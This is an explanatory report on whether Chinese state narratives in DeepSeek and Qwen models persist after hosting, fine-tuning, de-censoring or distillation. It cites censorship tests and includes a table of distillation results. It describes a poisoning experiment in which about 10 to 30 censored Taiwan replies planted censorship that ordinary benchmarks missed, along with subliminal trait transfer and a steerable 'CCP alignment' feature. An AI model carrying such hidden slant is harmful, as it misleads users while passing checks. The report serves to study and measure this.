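
Whether the narratives persist depends on what a developer does with the model. A developer can run DeepSeek's weights unchanged on another server, fine-tune them for an unrelated job such as coding, fine-tune them specifically to remove the narratives, or train a different model on DeepSeek's answers, which is called distillation. The evidence that the narratives persist is strong for unchanged weights and much more limited for fine-tuned ones. With distillation, persistence seems to depend largely on whether the training examples include political material.

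Much of the evidence is about Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, because developers build on it more than on any other family. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, Qwen was the starting point for 39% of the fine-tuned models that appeared on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, in the first half of 2025.

### Unchanged weights on another server

CAISI's test is relevant here because it used downloaded weights. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, most of them from Reddit and Twitter, after discarding any that an American model flagged as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3% with stock statements favourable to China and refused the other 2.7%.

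The researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so this collection can't show how often R1 censors in general. They also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. When they put the original 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek's V3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, it gave stock answers to 12.9% and refused 0.5%. V3 was bound to look better than R1 on prompts chosen because R1 had censored them, but running it on an American company's cloud didn't remove the censorship.

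A former State Department official argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026) that running a Chinese model on one's own hardware doesn't stop it from repeating Party positions, for example by denying that the 1989 killings in Beijing took place. The official accepts that users can inspect and fine-tune open weights, but considers this insufficient protection and expects Beijing's version of history to become the "global default" as businesses build the models into their products.

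The argument is right about unchanged weights, but it doesn't establish what happens after fine-tuning, because the author cites no test of a fine-tuned model. The author also says CAISI found the alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in English, Mandarin and other languages. CAISI's 2025 scores don't show that, since the newer Kimi K2 Thinking only matched R1-0528 in Chinese.

### How political behaviour can sit in the weights

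As a model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for features, patterns that correspond to a concept or a behaviour. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) searched for features that one model has and another lacks. They trained a tool on the activations of two models reading the same text and reserved part of the tool for patterns found in only one model.

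One of their comparisons paired OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1-0528's outputs. In the DeepSeek model, they found a feature they labelled "CCP alignment". Strengthening it made the model give propaganda-like answers, and weakening it removed the censorship.

This gives a plausible reason why fine-tuning for an unrelated job might leave the behaviour in place. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. If those examples are all about accounting, little in the training would directly weaken a pattern that matters mainly for questions about Tibet. Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't test this by fine-tuning the model, so it remains an inference.

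Their result also doesn't show that DeepSeek passed the feature on, because the researchers found a similar one in Alibaba's ordinary Qwen3-8B. They make no claim about where either feature came from. The DeepSeek model could have got its feature from R1-0528's answers, its Qwen starting point, or both. They also found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama, so political features of this kind aren't unique to Chinese models.

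### Fine-tuning for another purpose

Businesses already retrain Chinese models for their own products. Semafor reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, drew criticism in March 2026 for basing its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. The most useful numbers on retrained Chinese models come from Japan and cover Qwen rather than DeepSeek.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, counted 19 open models that Japanese companies had developed from Chinese ones. Three used R1 or one of its distilled versions, but the four that the researchers tested were all built on Qwen. They asked these models 300 questions in Chinese, taken from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for checking that models follow China's political rules. They then searched each reply for phrases that signal a refusal or a hedge, such as "sorry" or "as an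 AI language model".

The 17 Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions on average. Of the four Japanese models, all fine-tuned for the Japanese market, two did so on none, one on 11% and one on 35.7%. All four had gone through further training on Japanese text, and the researchers couldn't tell why the results differed so much.

Ito and Takaguchi withheld the names of the four models, so readers can't compare each one with the Qwen model it came from, and the Qwen models ranged from 29.7% to 67%. Some of the questions also ask for help spreading false information, which a cautious model from any country might refuse. One of Meta's Llama models refused 21.3% of the time.

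A phrase search measures refusals and hedges but misses framing, which the researchers did find when they read the replies. One Japanese model's reply described Taiwan as "an inseparable part of China", and another's described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". These replies are good evidence that official positions can survive retraining abroad, but the researchers give no count of such answers. Their reading also suggested that the two models with no refusals had lost much of their political character.

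For *Guided Intelligence*, researchers at the China Media Project looked directly for framing, with funding from the Swedish agency. They asked models from ten companies questions in several languages and read the answers for what they call hard and soft propaganda. The sample included original Chinese models and models that others had built on them. No model was completely free of information guidance, and the researchers say developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it.

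"Completely free" is a strict standard, however. A model would fail it whether it gave one slanted answer in a hundred or ninety. The study is qualitative, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much of the slant a given round of fine-tuning is likely to remove. Its three case studies cover Qwen, Kimi K2 and the Malaysian chatbot NurAI. None is mainly about DeepSeek's own models, so the general finding isn't a measurement of DeepSeek.

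### Fine-tuning to remove the narratives

In early 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and put together 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. When Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 on their own 10,030 prompts, it refused none of them and gave no stock official answers.

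They also compared R1 1776's accuracy with that of the original R1, using a workaround to make R1 answer. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answer more factual in about 58% of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one case, GPT-4.1 faulted R1 1776 for describing the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. Those errors do little to advance Beijing's narratives, but they show that a developer can remove the official answers without replacing them with accurate ones.

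The comparison is limited because both judges were AI models and because a preference for one answer over another doesn't measure how many errors either contained. The researchers also didn't test MAI-DS-R1, a retrained R1 that Microsoft released for much the same purpose, so the result for Perplexity's model doesn't show how Microsoft's would perform.

A broader approach is to train a model to be honest in general. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) studied Qwen3 models that often state falsehoods about subjects such as Tiananmen and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, which indicates they know the facts. Fine-tuning them on generic honesty data was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers.

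That is encouraging for developers because it suggests they may not need to list every censored topic in advance. It is also a better test than counting refusals, since it measures whether the answers are true. But the fine-tuning result is for Qwen3. The researchers also tried their strongest methods on DeepSeek-R1 and other large models, but those methods don't change the models' weights, according to their online post, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge*. So the study doesn't show that honesty fine-tuning would work on DeepSeek.

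### Why a model can stop refusing and keep the framing

Some developers have tried to uncensor DeepSeek by suppressing its refusals, but this may achieve little on its own. In Naseh and colleagues' data, about 270 of the 10,030 replies that R1 censored were refusals, and about 9,760 were official answers. A developer who eliminated every refusal and changed nothing else would leave more than 97% of the censored replies as they were.

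Training a model not to refuse teaches it to answer, but the answer can still be a fluent statement of Beijing's position. China Media Project researchers report that uncensored copies of DeepSeek still steered readers toward that position.

Newer Qwen models show that refusals and framing can also change independently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested several Qwen models on 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of them, and two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. An AI judge rated how closely the remaining answers followed the Party line, on a scale where 5 means pure talking points. The average was 4.83 for the older model and 5.00 for each of the newer ones.

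With only sixteen questions, the difference between 4.83 and 5.00 is too small to prove that the framing got worse, but it didn't improve as the refusals disappeared. A buyer who checked only whether the model answers would have concluded that Alibaba had relaxed its censorship.

Language makes such checks even less reliable. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), four Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. A model deflects when, for example, it points the user toward official channels without refusing. A company that tests its retrained model by counting refusals in English could therefore miss most of the deflection that remains.

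### Distillation into a different model

DeepSeek released R1 alongside six smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. In May 2025, Naseh and colleagues reported how these models responded to the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

| Distilled model | Stock official answer | Immediate refusal | Reasoning, then a refusal or stock answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
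| Qwen 1.5B | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| Llama 8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

*Share of 10,030 English prompts, from Naseh and colleagues. The numbers in the model names give their size in billions of parameters.*

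Even the model that censored the most did so on only about 30 of the prompts, mostly ones about Tiananmen. The researchers think a few censored examples may have slipped into the training data. Taken alone, the table suggests that almost none of R1's political behaviour passed to its student models.

Frank got a very different result from a 7B distilled model, apparently the one in the table's second row. People who read 32 of its Chinese-language responses classed 78% as propaganda and none as accurate, and found no refusals.

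The two results may both be right, because the studies tested different things. Naseh and colleagues asked questions in English and looked for refusals and stock answers, while Frank asked hostile questions in Chinese and had people read the replies for framing. Frank's sample is tiny, but a second reader largely agreed with the first about which replies were propaganda. The distilled models' near-zero rates therefore support the claim that they rarely reproduce R1's most recognizable censorship in English, but don't prove that they are free of Party narratives.

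Some of the propaganda that Frank found may have come from Qwen rather than R1. The 7B student started as a Qwen model, and an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its responses to the same questions. To isolate R1's contribution, researchers would need to ask the exact starting model the same questions before and after distillation.

Naseh and colleagues tested in a controlled experiment whether distillation can transfer R1's censorship. They took 1,000 training examples designed to teach reasoning, added a few of R1's censored replies about Taiwan, and fine-tuned a Qwen 7B model on the mixture. The model gave censored replies to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan when ten such replies were added, and to 95.5% when 30 were added. The censorship also spread to some other political subjects, while scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed.

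So a developer can pass the behaviour on with little political material, and ordinary performance tests may not reveal it. A company that distils DeepSeek into a general-purpose chatbot using millions of varied questions could easily include 30 about Taiwan, while one that uses only tax calculations probably wouldn't.

CTGT, a San Francisco company that customizes models for regulated industries, tested something close to the tax case. In July 2026 it reported training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on finance tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work on the forum Hacker News, under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

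The test used 152 matched pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair concerned China and the other a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely tracked 96 human scores. The measure was the gap between the scores for the two answers in each pair. A model that is equally evasive about both famines has a gap near zero, so general caution doesn't count as pro-China censorship.

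On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's gap was about 45 points, while every student stayed within one point of its starting model. Semafor reports that DeepSeek denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Comparing answers tests framing better than counting refusals does, because DeepSeek both refused questions and whitewashed its answers.

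The result is convincing for the case CTGT tested, but that case is narrow. The training data contained nothing sensitive about China, and the company's write-up, as quoted in the forum discussion, lists only 220 training prompts. Several commenters thought the outcome was obvious. Gorlla replied that the company had expected it too, but that the debate needed data.

The outcome wasn't quite guaranteed, because a teacher's traits can pass to a student through examples unrelated to them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the behaviour of two teacher models and trained students only on harmless data. The students still picked up some of the unwanted behaviour.

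Earlier research suggests that this happens mainly when the teacher and student come from the same original model, as Gorlla acknowledges, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and gpt-oss come from different ones. CTGT tested only one combination of teacher and base model family and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. It also has a commercial interest in reassuring cautious clients about distillation, although Semafor says the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese ones. CTGT has released its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the work.

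CTGT started with an American model that lacked the censorship and found that a small amount of finance training didn't add it. Semafor draws a broader conclusion than this experiment allows when it suggests that censorship is easy to "strip away". CTGT didn't test whether the censorship would go away if a company fine-tuned DeepSeek's own weights on the same finance problems. Gorlla says CTGT next plans to distil a Chinese teacher into a model such as Qwen, where he thinks transfer is more likely.
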